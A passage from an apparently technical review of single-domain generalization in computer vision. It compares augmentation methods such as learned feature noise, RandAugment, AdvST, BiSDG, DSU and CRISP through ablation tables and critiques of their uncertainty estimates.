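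*Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* found a much larger benefit from adding generated images. Images generated from the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name raised average accuracy on PACS from 46.6% to 58.8%. About 80% of that gain came from training on sketches, where accuracy rose from 27.5% to 66.9%. Photographs are one of the target domains when sketches are the source, so the generator supplied images of a target domain.

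The follow-up method, PAPT++, adds an adversarial search. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAPT++*, first generate 32 varied reference images for each class. They then adjust the diffusion model to minimize

L_den − λ L_risk

L_risk is the current classifier's loss on the generated images, so training favours images the classifier gets wrong. L_den measures how badly the diffusion model removes noise from the reference images. Including it discourages the model from raising L_risk by drawing something other than the named class. The classifier trains on the source data and 16 new images per class, and the cycle repeats eight times. The method applies the same idea as learned noise to a much larger family of possible changes.

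Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 82.3%, against 68.9% for ERM. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections that differ mainly in background and viewpoint, it was 74.2%, against 59.6% for ERM. The table shows the PACS accuracy, in percent, that Xu, Cheng and colleagues report for each source, averaged over its three targets.

| Source | ERM | Progressive random convolutions | PAPT++ |
|---|---|---|---|
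| Art paintings | 65.4 | 77.0 | 70.0 |
| Cartoons | 64.2 | 78.5 | 80.5 |
| Photographs | 33.7 | 57.1 | 61.1 |
| Sketches | 34.2 | 62.9 | 82.2 |
| Average | 49.3 | 68.9 | 73.4 |

PAPT++ has the highest average, but its lead over random convolutions comes entirely from the sketch source. Over the other three sources, PAPT++ averages 70.5%, while random convolutions, which use no generated images, average 70.9%. The gain over ERM also depends on a weak baseline, since Choi and colleagues measured a higher ERM result, 63.2%, on the same benchmark. The generator seems most useful when the source lacks something basic, as sketches lack colour and texture.

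The paper's own theory includes the sceptics' objection. It bounds the average loss on a target by the worst loss over the images the generator can produce, plus the maximum possible loss times a coverage gap. The gap measures how far the target lies from anything the generator can produce, and nobody can measure it without target data. If the maximum loss is 5 and the gap is 0.2, this adds 1.0 to the bound, which is large compared with the loss of about 0.1 for a prediction that gives the correct class 90% probability.

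### Real shifts are not arbitrary

Supporters of augmentation can accept the impossibility argument but reply that it concerns targets nobody expects to meet. Hospitals, for example, treat the same diseases and buy similar scanners. SynthSeg relies on the assumption that scanner settings change the brightness of tissue but not the anatomy, and that assumption held on real scans. One source and a correct assumption of this kind can be enough to train a useful model, even though no method works on every target.

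They can also reply that a model may ignore a factor even at values outside the range used in training. Consider a linear model that scores an image as w₁ × shape + w₂ × brightness. If training varies brightness between −1 and 1 independently of the label, the best value of w₂ is zero, so even a brightness of 100 has no effect. This would help explain why training on street scenes repainted as unrealistic paintings worked on real photographs. But a deep network isn't linear and can ignore brightness between −1 and 1 while still reacting strongly at 100, so experiments have to show how far the invariance extends.

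In the rotation experiment by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, training on upright images and 60° rotations was enough for small unseen rotations but not for large ones. Adding random crops and flips increased the error when there was little training data but reduced it when there was more, including at 135°. The improvement at 135° might reflect invariance extending to a rotation absent from training, or, if the flips were vertical, training images that were closer to the target. Flipping an image rotated by 60° top to bottom gives a mirror image rotated by 120°.

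## Does learned noise beat random augmentation?

Learned feature noise beats random noise on the same features by about ten points on the digits. It has no such lead over random changes to the images themselves, like rotations and colour shifts. RandAugment, which picks these changes at random, scores 66.4% on the digits in several published comparisons, while the full 2021 method scores 61.3%. Some newer methods learn how strongly to rotate or recolour an image and score higher than RandAugment, but they differ from it in so many other ways that it's hard to say how much the learning contributes.

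### The 2021 ablation

Qiao and Peng retrained their model with parts of the noise fixed or removed. The table shows accuracy in percent, with standard deviations. The CIFAR-10-C results are for the highest severity.

| Version | Digits | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian noise (mean 0, spread 1) | 51.0 ± 0.36 | 64.0 ± 0.18 |
| Learned noise, no adversarial objective | 51.8 ± 0.71 | 60.0 ± 0.55 |
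| Learned shift, no sampling | 59.7 ± 0.70 | 67.0 ± 0.57 |
| Learned spread, mean fixed at 0 | 60.5 ± 0.75 | 69.1 ± 0.61 |
| Learned mean, spread fixed at 1 | 60.7 ± 0.65 | 69.5 ± 0.60 |
| Full method | 61.3 ± 0.73 | 70.2 ± 0.62 |

ERM scores 49.3% on the digits, so fixed noise adds less than two points. Learning the noise adds little more unless training includes the adversarial objective, which favours noise that raises the classifier's loss. On CIFAR-10-C, learned noise without this objective did four points worse than fixed noise, probably because only the meta-update then trains the auxiliary network. The meta-update lowers the classifier's loss, so the network learns noise that the classifier can easily handle.

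Most of the gain therefore came from the adversarial objective, and sampling added a little. Without sampling, each feature shifted by exactly Softplus(μ), and accuracy fell by 1.6 points on the digits and 3.2 on CIFAR-10-C. Learning both the mean and the spread was at most 1.1 points better than learning only one of them, with overlapping error bars. The difference may be small because either one can make the noise larger. Softplus turns a wider spread into a larger average shift. The meta-learning loop also added little. Replacing it with ordinary training on the source and noisy data together lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on the digits and 1.5 on CIFAR-10-C.

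The ten-point lead over fixed noise probably somewhat overstates the benefit of learning. The fixed noise raises every feature by about 0.8 on average, regardless of the feature's usual size. This overwhelms a filter whose responses are around 0.1 but barely affects one whose responses are around 20. Qiao and Peng report only this one strength of fixed noise, whereas they tuned the penalty on the learned noise. Random noise scaled to each filter might close some of the gap.

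### Random choices from a library

RandAugment uses a different kind of randomness. *Adversarial and Random Transformations for Robust Domain Adaptation and Generalization* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses a typical version. For each training image, it picks two operations at random from a list of 17 and applies them in turn. The list includes rotation, shearing, changes in brightness and contrast, colour inversion, and cutting out a patch. A single number from 0 to 10 sets the strength. The paper uses 9, which for rotation means 27° out of a maximum of 30°.

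Random augmentation doesn't depend on the classifier's errors, but its list of operations reflects a lot of human knowledge. People chose operations that usually keep the label correct and that resemble differences between real images. Gaussian noise on features uses no such knowledge, which is a disadvantage on images but also the reason the noise carries over to text.

*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) compares several methods on the digits, including its own, BiSDG. The table below combines some of the paper's scores with results for learned feature noise, Choi and colleagues' progressive random convolutions, and the method introduced in *Single Domain Generalization with Adversarial Memory* (Yan, Heidari and Guo, 2025). All figures are percentages.

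| Method | Year | Source of variety | SVHN | Average of four targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | none | 27.8 | 49.3 |
| Learned feature noise | 2021 | adversarial noise on features | 43.3 | 61.3 |
| RandAugment | 2020 | random image operations | 54.8 | 66.4 |
| PDEN | 2021 | learned image generator | 62.2 | 74.8 |
| AdvST | 2023 | random operations with adversarial settings | 67.5 | 80.1 |
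| Adversarial memory | 2025 | adversarial changes to stored features | 70.2 | 80.5 |
| Progressive random convolutions | 2023 | random filters | 69.7 | 81.4 |
| BiSDG | 2026 | hand-built groups of image operations | 70.1 | 82.7 |

The best score in the table is more than 20 points above that of learned feature noise, but not all of the progress comes from methods that search for damaging changes. Progressive random convolutions, which don't learn what to change, come second. BiSDG's own comparison omits them and lists AdvST as the runner-up.

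PDEN trains a generator that produces new image domains in stages by changing colours and geometry. An added loss keeps the classes distinguishable. Choi and colleagues timed a training step at 31.8 milliseconds for PDEN and 12.0 milliseconds for their own random augmentation method, which also scored higher.

AdvST combines the two approaches. It randomly picks a chain of up to three operations from a list of twelve, then adjusts their settings to raise the classifier's loss, with a penalty for moving the embedding too far. For example, it might start with a slight rotation and increase it because the classifier fails on tilted digits. Three of the twelve operations have no settings to learn, so a good part of AdvST is still random augmentation.

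An ablation in *AdvST* gives the best evidence that the type of image change matters. An adversarial search over individual pixels averaged 59.3% accuracy on the digits, while a search over the settings of image operations averaged 77.0%. Both searches had the same objective, raising the classifier's loss, so the 17.7-point gain came from changing what the search could alter. Adding two more losses raised the average to 80.0%.

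The ablation doesn't include a model that draws its settings at random from the same twelve operations. RandAugment's published scores of 66.4% and 71.8% are about 11 and 5 points below the 77.0% version, which suggests that the search might account for a gain of that size. This is only a rough guess, because RandAugment uses a different list of operations and the training set-ups differ.

The search also takes a lot of compute. Each step takes about as much as an ordinary training step, because the gradient has to pass through the whole classifier. With up to 20 search steps per image, an epoch could take 21 times as much compute as with ERM, although stopping the search early reduces this. A random method could use the same compute to train on many more altered images.

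The adversarial memory method shows that high scores don't require a good library of image operations. Yan and colleagues store feature vectors from source images in a memory. For each new image, the network compares the image's feature vector z with the stored ones, computes an average weighted towards similar vectors, and gives the classifier both z and the average. The classifier's input for an unfamiliar house number is therefore partly a blend of MNIST features.

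To diversify the memory, they change the stored vectors in repeated steps:

z_new = z + η × (gradient of the loss) + √(2η) × (random Gaussian noise)

The gradient moves the vector towards higher loss, while the noise spreads the results out. This resembles Qiao and Peng's method, but removing the adversarial step lowered the score by only 2.8 points, from 80.5% to 77.7%. Most of the gain over ERM therefore came from the memory and the training built around it.

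### Hand-built domains and the "lottery"

BiSDG has the highest score in the table without searching over image operations at all. Its designers built five surrogate domains by hand, each from three operations:

- colour shifts (hue and saturation, contrast, and solarization, which reverses bright tones)
- geometric distortion (rotation, translation and shearing)
- photometric degradation (inversion, fewer colour levels and histogram equalization)
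- altered texture (sharpening, cut-out patches and contrast)
- altered scale and shape (scaling, rotation and cut-out patches)

A second network, called the domain prompt encoder, takes a batch of images from one domain and outputs a scale γ and a shift β for each feature. The classifier then replaces each feature value z with γ(z − m)/s + β, where m and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation in that batch. AdaIN rescales features in the same way, but takes the new scale and shift from a painting. If two batches differ only in their features' means and standard deviations, and get the same γ and β, the classifier makes the same predictions for both.

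Training has two levels. The inner level trains the classifier on unaltered source images and penalizes it if a small worst-case change to the pixels alters its predictions. The outer level trains the encoder to reduce the classifier's loss on the five surrogate domains. The surrogate images therefore affect the classifier mainly through the encoder.

The paper justifies this design by arguing that earlier methods face a "lottery" in which they do well on targets similar to the augmented data and poorly on others. It doesn't measure how similar the targets are to that data, but AdvST's experiments support the claim. Removing any one of the twelve operations lowered the average digit score, but the effect varied a lot between targets. Scaling mattered most for USPS, whose digits are larger than MNIST's. Translation mattered most for SYN, yet accuracy on MNIST-M rose without it. So the best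 library of operations depends on the target, which is unseen during training.

BiSDG probably still depends on luck in matching its augmentations to the target shift. Its five surrogate domains include changes of scale, position, colour and contrast, which are many of the differences between MNIST and the four targets. The encoder can't learn about kinds of change that never occur in those domains. The hand-built list works impressively well on all four targets, but this mostly shows that the designers picked useful operations.

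BiSDG still uses an adversarial component, the penalty on worst-case pixel changes, and removing it lowered the average from 82.7% to 79.2%. Skipping the standardization by m and s lowered it to 81.2%. The paper reports no results for the five hand-built domains without the encoder, so their value alone is unclear. The encoder may also give BiSDG an unfair advantage at test time. If it processes target images in whole batches, as it does with training images, the classifier receives information about the target's overall appearance, whereas a RandAugment model classifies each image on its own.

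### When random alterations conflict

Random augmentation may also do worse than it could because the alterations interfere with each other. Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, argue that a network can forget what it learned from one altered version of an image when it trains on another. They call two versions "evil twins" if their gradients have opposite signs for many of the network's weights, so that a training step on one raises weights that a step on the other lowers.

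Cho and Chunara approximate the gradient on an altered image x + δ as g + Mδ, where g is the gradient on the original image x and M describes how the gradient changes with the pixels. The larger the typical change δ, the less the two gradients align. If g has length 1 and Mδ is perpendicular to it, the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.71 when Mδ has length 1 and 0.32 when it has length 3. They conclude that random augmentation causes more gradient conflict than learned augmentation because it is more varied.

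This part of the argument is weaker than the experiments. A cosine of 0.32 means the gradients are poorly aligned but not opposed. In the approximation, the changes also average zero, so their effects on the gradient cancel out over many images. And learned augmentation doesn't always make smaller changes, since M-ADA is designed to push its images away from the source.

In the main experiment, Cho and Chunara trained a network on MNIST digits rotated 45° clockwise, retrained it on digits at another angle, and tested it on the first angle again.

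| Difference between the two angles | Accuracy at the first angle | Weights with opposite gradient signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 98.7% | 26.1% |
| 30° | 92.1% | 30.6% |
| 50° | 62.4% | 33.0% |
| 70° | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| 90° | 25.2% | 34.1% |

The network forgot a lot, but the opposite signs explain only part of it. Between 50° and 90°, accuracy fell by another 37 points while the share of opposite signs hardly changed. Forgetting was also more likely in this experiment than in normal training with RandAugment, because the network trained on one angle at a time. When each image in a batch gets its own random operations, each training step averages over many of them, and the network keeps seeing every kind of change.

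They address this by averaging the network's weights over time. The program regularly saves a snapshot of the weights. Some steps later, it finds the 80% of weights that changed most since the snapshot and replaces each with the average of its old and new values. A weight that moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. This keeps part of what the network learned from earlier alterations without storing any images.

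With this change, RandAugment's average rose from 71.8% to 78.9% on the digits and from 49.5% to 58.4% on PACS with photographs as the source. More than half of the gain on the digits came from SYN, where accuracy rose by 15 points. Storing altered images and training on them again helped less, raising the averages to 73.7% and 52.2%.

These gains are large for a simple method, and they put RandAugment ahead of PDEN, which scored 74.8% and 56.1%. But reduced forgetting may explain only part of them. Cho and Chunara note that weight averaging also smooths the loss and acts somewhat like an ensemble, which could help any network. They didn't test averaging with ERM or learned augmentation. If it also added seven points to PDEN, PDEN would again rank above RandAugment.

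Their tests on larger datasets include a more direct comparison, because they ran PDEN and RandAugment themselves. PDEN's learned augmentation beat plain RandAugment on all three datasets: 54.3% against 50.0% on Office-Home, 77.4% against 72.4% on VLCS, and 24.4% against 23.2% on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs. Plain RandAugment also scored below ERM on Office-Home and VLCS. But with weight averaging, a change to the training procedure that takes little extra computation, RandAugment beat PDEN on all three, scoring 59.5%, 78.2% and 26.1%.

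### Why the published scores don't settle it

Even the baseline scores vary between papers. *AdvST*, Yan and colleagues and the BiSDG paper all report a 66.4% average for RandAugment on the digits, with identical scores on every target, so they are probably repeating a single measurement. Cho and Chunara report 71.8% for nominally the same method. The 5.4-point difference is about twice BiSDG's lead over AdvST.

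Cho and Chunara also describe their digit classifier as a three-layer network without convolutions, whereas the others used a convolutional one. But their table repeats the ERM scores from the convolutional network, so the table may combine results from different architectures. Choi and colleagues reran ERM and got 52.0% instead of the usual 49.3%.

The disagreement is worse on PACS. With photographs as the source, ERM scored 56.3% in Choi and colleagues' runs but 33.7% in the PAPT++ paper's comparison. *AdvST* lists RandAugment at 44.6% with the same type of network that Choi and colleagues used. That is almost 12 points below their ERM result, but differences in training are at least as likely to explain the gap as RandAugment itself.

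The papers also tune their methods differently. Qiao and Peng chose settings by accuracy on the target sets, while Choi and colleagues selected trained models using held-out source images. Cho and Chunara found the 80% rule through a search for which they also report target accuracies. This probably matters little for their results, because averaging all the weights would have scored only about one point lower on the digits and on PACS.

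A fair test would compare two models with the same network, source images, operations and range for each setting. One would draw the settings at random, while the other would search for settings that raise its loss. Both should use the same additional losses and weight averaging, and the random model should get extra computing time equal to what the other uses for searching. Researchers should tune both equally, using only source data. For feature noise, the random version should also match the learned one in where the noise enters and its average size, so that only its direction differs.

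A useful third model would try several random settings for each image and keep the most damaging one. If it performed as well as the gradient search, hard examples would matter more than the method used to find them. RSDA, an existing random-search method, scored 68.5% on the digits, only two points above the lower RandAugment figure.

Xiao and colleagues came closest to such a test by comparing random and adversarial geometric changes on PACS, using the same network and averaging three runs. The adversarial version trains a small network to choose the shift, rotation, scaling and shear that most change the classifier's prediction. The table shows accuracy in percent.

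| Changes used in training | Average | Sketches | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random geometry | 75.5 | 67.0 | 91.4 |
| Adversarial geometry | 76.2 | 69.7 | 90.8 |
| Random colour | 76.4 | 71.4 | 90.2 |
| Random colour and random geometry | 76.5 | 69.1 | 91.6 |
| Random colour and adversarial geometry | 77.4 | 72.4 | 91.2 |

Searching improved the average by 0.8 points without colour changes and by 1.0 with them. Most of the gain came from sketches, and accuracy on photographs fell slightly. Random colour changes alone did as well as adversarial geometry alone, so the choice of operations mattered about as much as the search. However, these models were trained on three source domains, and the small network could also rescale images, an operation missing from the random list.

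Xiao and colleagues' single-source experiment on CIFAR-10-C is more favourable to searching. Adversarial geometric changes alone beat random geometric and colour changes combined on most corruptions at the highest severity, even though the adversarial changes didn't alter colours. Adding random colour changes to the adversarial geometric ones worked better still.

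## Do the uncertainty estimates point to real shifts?

An uncertainty estimate made from source data can help decide how much noise to add to each feature, but there is little evidence that it predicts how far a new domain will differ from the source or how many errors the model will make there. This is hard to judge partly because papers use "uncertainty" for at least three quantities.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | When it is large |
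|---|---|---|
| Spread of the learned feature noise | adversarial training | wide noise raises the loss without moving the embedding much |
| Spread of feature statistics within a batch | differences between source images | the source images vary in style |
| Spread of the network's weights | Bayesian training | many different weights fit the source data about equally well |

### From easy domains to hard ones

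Qiao and Peng say their augmented domains gradually go from easy to hard because σ, the spread of the learned noise, grows. Their evidence is pictures from MNIST at several points in training. Some show how much the noise changes each feature, and others plot the source and augmented domains in two dimensions.

The pictures fit the claim but don't test much of it. The noise changes a feature by Softplus(e), which grows if either the mean of e or its spread σ grows. If the mean rises from −1 to 1 while σ stays the same, Softplus at the mean rises from 0.31 to 1.31, so larger changes don't have to come from a larger σ. A plot of distances also doesn't measure how hard a domain is for the classifier.

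Growth in σ also seems to contribute little to accuracy, since fixing σ at 1 lowered it by less than a point in the earlier ablation. A growing mean could still produce an easy-to-hard progression even if σ doesn't. Training on the same noise in shuffled order would show whether the order matters.

Qiao and Peng's finding that most of the noise falls on the background is weak evidence that the noise is placed where real shifts occur. Ink covers only about a fifth of a typical MNIST image, so evenly spread noise would also fall mostly on the background. Noise there is useful because MNIST and house numbers have different backgrounds. But the adversarial search has no information about house numbers and puts noise there only because that raises the classifier's loss.

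For the same reason, σ need not match the size of a real shift. For example, raising the penalty weight β shrinks the noise but doesn't bring SVHN any closer to MNIST. The noise may also grow simply because the classifier learns to withstand small changes, so only larger ones raise its loss.

Adding the standard Gaussian that Qiao and Peng left out of their objective wouldn't help either, because it would pull σ towards 1 however different the next hospital was. Matching σ to real shifts would require examples of those shifts or outside knowledge of their size.

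### The domain uncertainty score

After training, σ has a second use as a warning about unfamiliar data. Peng and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in an unknown environment, where it is important to know how far to trust the model. The auxiliary network processes unlabelled data from the new domain and outputs the spread of noise it would add. The domain uncertainty score is the relative change from the source:

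|σ(T) − σ(S)| / σ(S)

where S is the source domain and T the target. If the spread is 0.20 on the source and 0.26 on the target, the score is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. A target with a spread of 0.14 also scores 0.30. If a wider spread means more uncertainty, the second target should count as less uncertain than the source itself, but the score treats the two targets alike. It measures how much σ has changed, which could make it a reasonable alarm for unfamiliar data but makes it hard to interpret as a level of risk.

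The formula also uses one σ per domain, but the auxiliary network outputs a value for every feature it perturbs. Suppose every σ is 0.20 on the source, and on the target half of them fall to 0.10 and the rest rise to 0.30. The average σ is still 0.20, so averaging first gives a score of zero. Calculating the absolute relative change for each feature and then averaging gives 0.50. Qiao and Peng don't specify which order they use.

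Qiao and Peng tested the domain uncertainty score by comparing it with the variance of 30 sampled outputs from a Bayesian neural network. The two estimates gave consistent results on the digits and CIFAR-10-C, and the domain uncertainty score took about a tenth of the time because it needs only one pass through the auxiliary network. They show the agreement in plots but give no correlation coefficient.

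The saving in time is useful, but agreement between two estimates doesn't show that either one predicts errors. Suppose hospital A's scans are brighter than the source scans, but the model handles them well. Hospital B's scans look just like the source scans, but the model makes many errors there because B labels smaller shadows as nodules. Both estimates could be high at A and low at B, so they would agree perfectly while wrongly suggesting that the model makes more errors at A. No estimate based only on the images can detect B's different labeling threshold.

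For changes in appearance, it is more plausible that the score is linked to the error rate. A score that tracked errors would be lowest on USPS, where Qiao and Peng's model was most accurate, and highest on SVHN. They do not report a correlation between the score and accuracy. Even a perfect match across the four targets would be limited evidence that the score tracks errors on a new one. CIFAR-10-C allows many more comparisons, but stronger corruption tends to both change the features and increase errors, so a correlation there might not carry over to natural shifts.

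### Uncertainty about the weights

An ordinary neural network has one value for each weight, such as 0.4. A Bayesian neural network has a distribution for each weight, such as a mean of 0.4 with a spread of 0.1, and drawing a value for every weight gives a slightly different classifier each time. If 30 of these classifiers all give a digit about a 90% probability of being a 3, uncertainty about the weights hardly affects the answer. If their probabilities range from 10% to 95%, the training data don't determine how to classify that digit.

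*A Bit More Bayesian* (Xiao, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses weight distributions in both the layer that produces the features and the classifier, with training that encourages features to stay the same across domains. It reports the best average accuracy on four benchmarks. Adversarial Bayesian augmentation, a single-source training method, generates altered images with a Bayesian network and uses an adversarial objective to make them difficult. Better accuracy is a good reason to use such methods, but it doesn't show that their predictions vary most on the domains where they make the most errors.

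More source data usually makes a Bayesian network more certain about its weights, even if the source is no closer to the target. Another 50,000 MNIST digits, for example, would narrow the weight distributions without adding information about house numbers. Networks drawn from these distributions may still disagree on unfamiliar images, which is why the method can flag such images, but they can also agree on a wrong answer if they all rely on the same misleading feature.

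### Calibration on a new domain

Calibration is a stricter requirement than detecting a shift. Suppose predictions with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time at the source hospital but only 70% of the time at a new one. Adjusting the model's confidence on source data can't fix this, because its confidence is already correct there. In Hu and colleagues' tests, corruptions alone made an ordinary network much worse calibrated, and a natural shift can also change the labels and class frequencies.

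An estimate can also rank domains correctly without being calibrated. If the domain uncertainty score is 0.10 at one hospital and 0.30 at another, the second may well be riskier, but the score doesn't give the probability of a wrong diagnosis at either. Converting the scores into error rates would require labelled data from several real domains, which single-domain generalization lacks.

### Estimating the range from a batch

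Li, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, take the amount of noise from differences between training images. Their method, DSU (Domain Shifts with Uncertainty), perturbs the same feature statistics that style transfer replaces. For each image and feature channel, the program computes the mean m and standard deviation s over all positions in the feature map. It then measures how much these values vary across the images in the batch, which gives two spreads, Σₘ and Σₛ. Each feature value h becomes

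h′ = (s + ε₁Σₛ) × (h − m)/s + (m + ε₂Σₘ)

where ε₁ and ε₂ are random draws from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose four images have channel means of 1, 2, 2 and 3, and standard deviations of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. Then Σₘ is 0.71 and Σₛ is 0.14. For an image with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, drawing ε₁ = −1 and ε₂ = 1 changes the standard deviation to 0.86 and the mean to 2.71. A feature value of 3, one standard deviation above the old mean, becomes 2.71 + 0.86 = 3.57.

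Li, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the test domain is unknown. They use batch variation because research on image generators found that the directions with the most variation tend to correspond to meaningful changes in the image. They hope that channels that vary a lot between training images are also the most likely to vary between domains. DSU adds no weights or losses and is used only during training.

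DSU performs well on natural shifts. With three source domains, it raised average accuracy on PACS from 79.0% to 84.1%. For models trained only on the video game images and tested on real streets in Cityscapes, it raised mIoU from 37.0 to 43.1. Li, Dai and colleagues also tested person re-identification, which means finding the same person in images from different cameras. Mean average precision rose from 25.8 to 32.0 for models trained on one camera network and tested on another, and from 26.7 to 32.4 when the two networks were swapped.

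Their ablations test whether the batch estimate is better than noise of a fixed size. The table shows percent accuracy on PACS and mIoU on Cityscapes.

| Noise on the channel statistics | PACS | Game to real streets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 37.0 |
| Fixed spread of 1 | 76.9 | 38.2 |
| Fixed spread of 0.1 | 81.2 | 39.8 |
| Fixed spread of 0.01 | 79.3 | 40.1 |
| Batch estimate, averaged over channels | 80.2 | 39.3 |
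| Batch estimate for each channel (DSU) | 84.1 | 43.1 |

DSU beat the best fixed spread by about three points on both tests. The best fixed spread was ten times larger on PACS than on the street scenes, so an estimate that adapts to the data saves some tuning. Averaging the estimate over all channels removed most of the benefit. This is the best evidence here that uncertainty estimated from source data contains information that helps on real shifts.

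But DSU may work mainly because it adapts its noise to the scale of each channel, while fixed noise doesn't. Channels with large values tend to vary more, so the batch estimate usually gives them more noise. Making the noise proportional to each channel's mean would have the same effect, without estimating how much the images differ. The ablations don't compare DSU with this alternative.

DSU also doesn't seem to need a precise estimate. On PACS, it improved accuracy by 3.9 points with batches of 16 images and by 4.8 points with batches of 256. The designer still chooses how often to apply the noise. *PatchDSU* (2025), which extends the method to recognizing spoken keywords, tunes this probability because the augmentation can affect accuracy on the source domain.

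### When the source images are too similar

The main objection to DSU is that images from one source may differ too little to show how other domains could differ. A follow-up paper, *Modeling Uncertain Feature Representation for Domain Generalization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023), makes this problem concrete by analysing DSU in a linear regression. In that setting, DSU has the same average effect as adding a penalty to the ordinary loss. For noise on the means, the penalty on a channel is Σₘ² times the squared size of its weights.

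In the example above, Σₘ² is 0.5. If the four channel means were 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 instead, Σₘ² would be 0.005, and the penalty on the same weights would be 100 times smaller. DSU therefore discourages the network from relying on channels that already vary within the source. If every training scan comes from one machine at one setting, a channel that responds to that setting may hardly vary. The network can then rely on that channel with almost no penalty, even though it may be the first to change at another hospital.

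This fits the results. The PACS models trained on three styles, so their batches already contained large differences between domains. The video game is a single source, but a fairly varied one, and Li, Dai and colleagues attribute part of the gain there to its diverse driving scenes. Training on images from a single scanner would be a much harder test.

Li, Hu and colleagues also correct test images that fall outside the range expected from the source. If a channel's mean or standard deviation lies too far from the training average, the program moves it part of the way back. For example, if the allowed range for the mean is 1 to 3 and the correction strength is 0.5, a mean of 4 is 1 above the limit and becomes 3.5. This raised accuracy on PACS from 84.1% to 85.2% without retraining. The gain suggests that the training noise doesn't prepare the network for every real shift, since moving unusual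 images back towards the source still helps.

Fan, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *Normalization Perturbation*, drop the estimate altogether. *Towards Robust Object Detection Invariant to Real-World Domain Shifts*, which presents the same method, argues that earlier methods either need several source domains with large differences in style or damage the content of the images. Normalization perturbation (NP) changes each feature value to

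h′ = αh + (β − α)m

where m is again the channel's mean, and α and β are random factors from a Gaussian with mean 1 and spread 0.75. This β has nothing to do with the penalty weight in Qiao and Peng's method. The channel's standard deviation is multiplied by α and its mean by β. With m = 2, α = 1.2 and β = 0.5, a feature value of 3 becomes 3.6 − 1.4 = 2.2. The typical change in the mean is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, whether the other images in the batch are similar or not. In the example with nearly identical images, DSU would typically change the mean by only 0.07.

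The designer chooses the spread of 0.75, as in other random augmentation, so NP assumes how much channels can change instead of estimating it. Because NP perturbs channels by multiplication, a channel that is near zero throughout the source stays near zero, even if fog or a new scanner would activate it strongly.

Fan and colleagues also tested a version called NP+ that brings back the batch estimate:

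h′ = αh + δ(β − α)m

Here δ is the variance of the channel's mean across the batch, divided by the largest such variance in any channel, so it is 1 for the channel whose mean varies most and close to 0 for channels whose means hardly vary. For detectors trained on clear-weather street photographs, NP+ scored slightly below NP in fog (43.2 against 44.0) and on a different collection of streets (29.9 against 30.1). Fan and colleagues attribute this to images from one domain differing only slightly in style. When they added images with random changes in colour, blur and brightness, NP+ scored slightly higher than NP (46.3 against 45.2, and 32.8 against 32.6).

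If the explanation is right, the batch estimate became useful only after a designer had added variety by hand, so it reflected the designer's choice of changes as well as the source. However, the differences are small, and the comparison is a weak test of the estimate because NP+ still multiplies every channel by α, even where δ is zero. The estimate only sets how far the channel's mean can move independently of its standard deviation.

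### Using noise to find unstable regions

Noise can also be useful without imitating real shifts. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use it in *CRISP* to find the parts of a medical image where a segmentation model's predictions are unstable. They say their Gaussian noise is "not meant to reproduce every real-world shift", although elsewhere they describe it as simulating a change of domain. The method instead assumes that pixels inside an organ or vessel usually keep a higher predicted probability than pixels outside it, even when a shift lowers all the probabilities.

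CRISP works in a loop:

1. The network encodes the image, and the program adds ten different draws of Gaussian noise, with a spread of 0.35, to the features in its deepest layer.
2. Each noisy version produces a map of probabilities. The program converts these to log-odds and sorts them into five grades between the lowest and highest values in the image.
3. Pixels with the top grade in all ten maps form a core that is probably part of the structure. Pixels above the lowest grade in at least one map form a wider region that probably contains all of it.
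4. The network receives both regions as extra inputs and segments the image again.

The loop typically takes about three rounds, and the area between the core and the wider region shrinks as it runs.

A general loss of confidence need not change grades based on rank. Suppose the log-odds in an image range from −6 to 4, and a vessel pixel has a value of 3, a probability of 95%. It lies 90% of the way up the range, in the top fifth. If a different scanner lowers every value by 3, the pixel's probability falls to 50%, but it is still 90% of the way up and keeps its grade. Grading by rank wouldn't help if the shift lowered vessel pixels more than their surroundings.

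Fang and colleagues tested three natural shifts. One model was trained on heart scans from one manufacturer's machines and tested on scans from three other manufacturers. Another was trained to find blood vessels in lung scans with a contrast agent, which makes the vessels brighter, and tested on scans without it. A third was trained on scans of healthy lungs and tested on scans of patients with COVID-19. The table shows Dice scores out of 100.

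| Shift | Source model | With the loop | With the loop and an added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other scanner manufacturers | 80.6 | 85.0 | 85.6 |
| No contrast agent | 33.3 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
| COVID-19 patients | 65.2 | 67.4 | 70.6 |

The added loss penalizes differences between the clean and noisy predictions in the uncertain area. On images without the contrast agent, 36% of the source model's segmentations scored below 30, and none of CRISP's did. These are large gains from a single source, but each score comes from one training run. The full procedure also takes about six times as much computation per image as a single prediction.

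The results support using unstable regions to improve a segmentation, but they are weaker evidence that the noise identifies where errors will occur. Fang and colleagues argue that the predicted structure always contains the core and always lies within the wider region. This relates the two regions to the model's prediction rather than to the true structure, and a vessel that receives the lowest grade in all ten maps falls outside both regions. They don't report what share of the wrong pixels lies in the uncertain area, which would directly test whether the noise identifies errors.

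The loop also trains the network for several more rounds and gives it its earlier predictions as inputs, so some of the gain may not come from the noise. Comparing it with a version that graded one noise-free prediction would show how much the ten noisy predictions add.

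## Do gains on constructed shifts carry over to natural ones?

Gains on constructed shifts carry over to some natural shifts, mainly those that change the style or sharpness of an image, but they carry over poorly when the new images differ in content. This matters for learned feature noise because its clearest gains came on CIFAR-10-C, a constructed shift.

### Two conflicting answers in 2020

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. Of these classifiers, 86 used a method for increasing robustness, such as special augmentation or adversarial training. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2 (a test set made by repeating the procedure that produced ImageNet's own), objects in unusual scenes, and video frames. The constructed shifts included 38 corruptions, restyled images and adversarial attacks.

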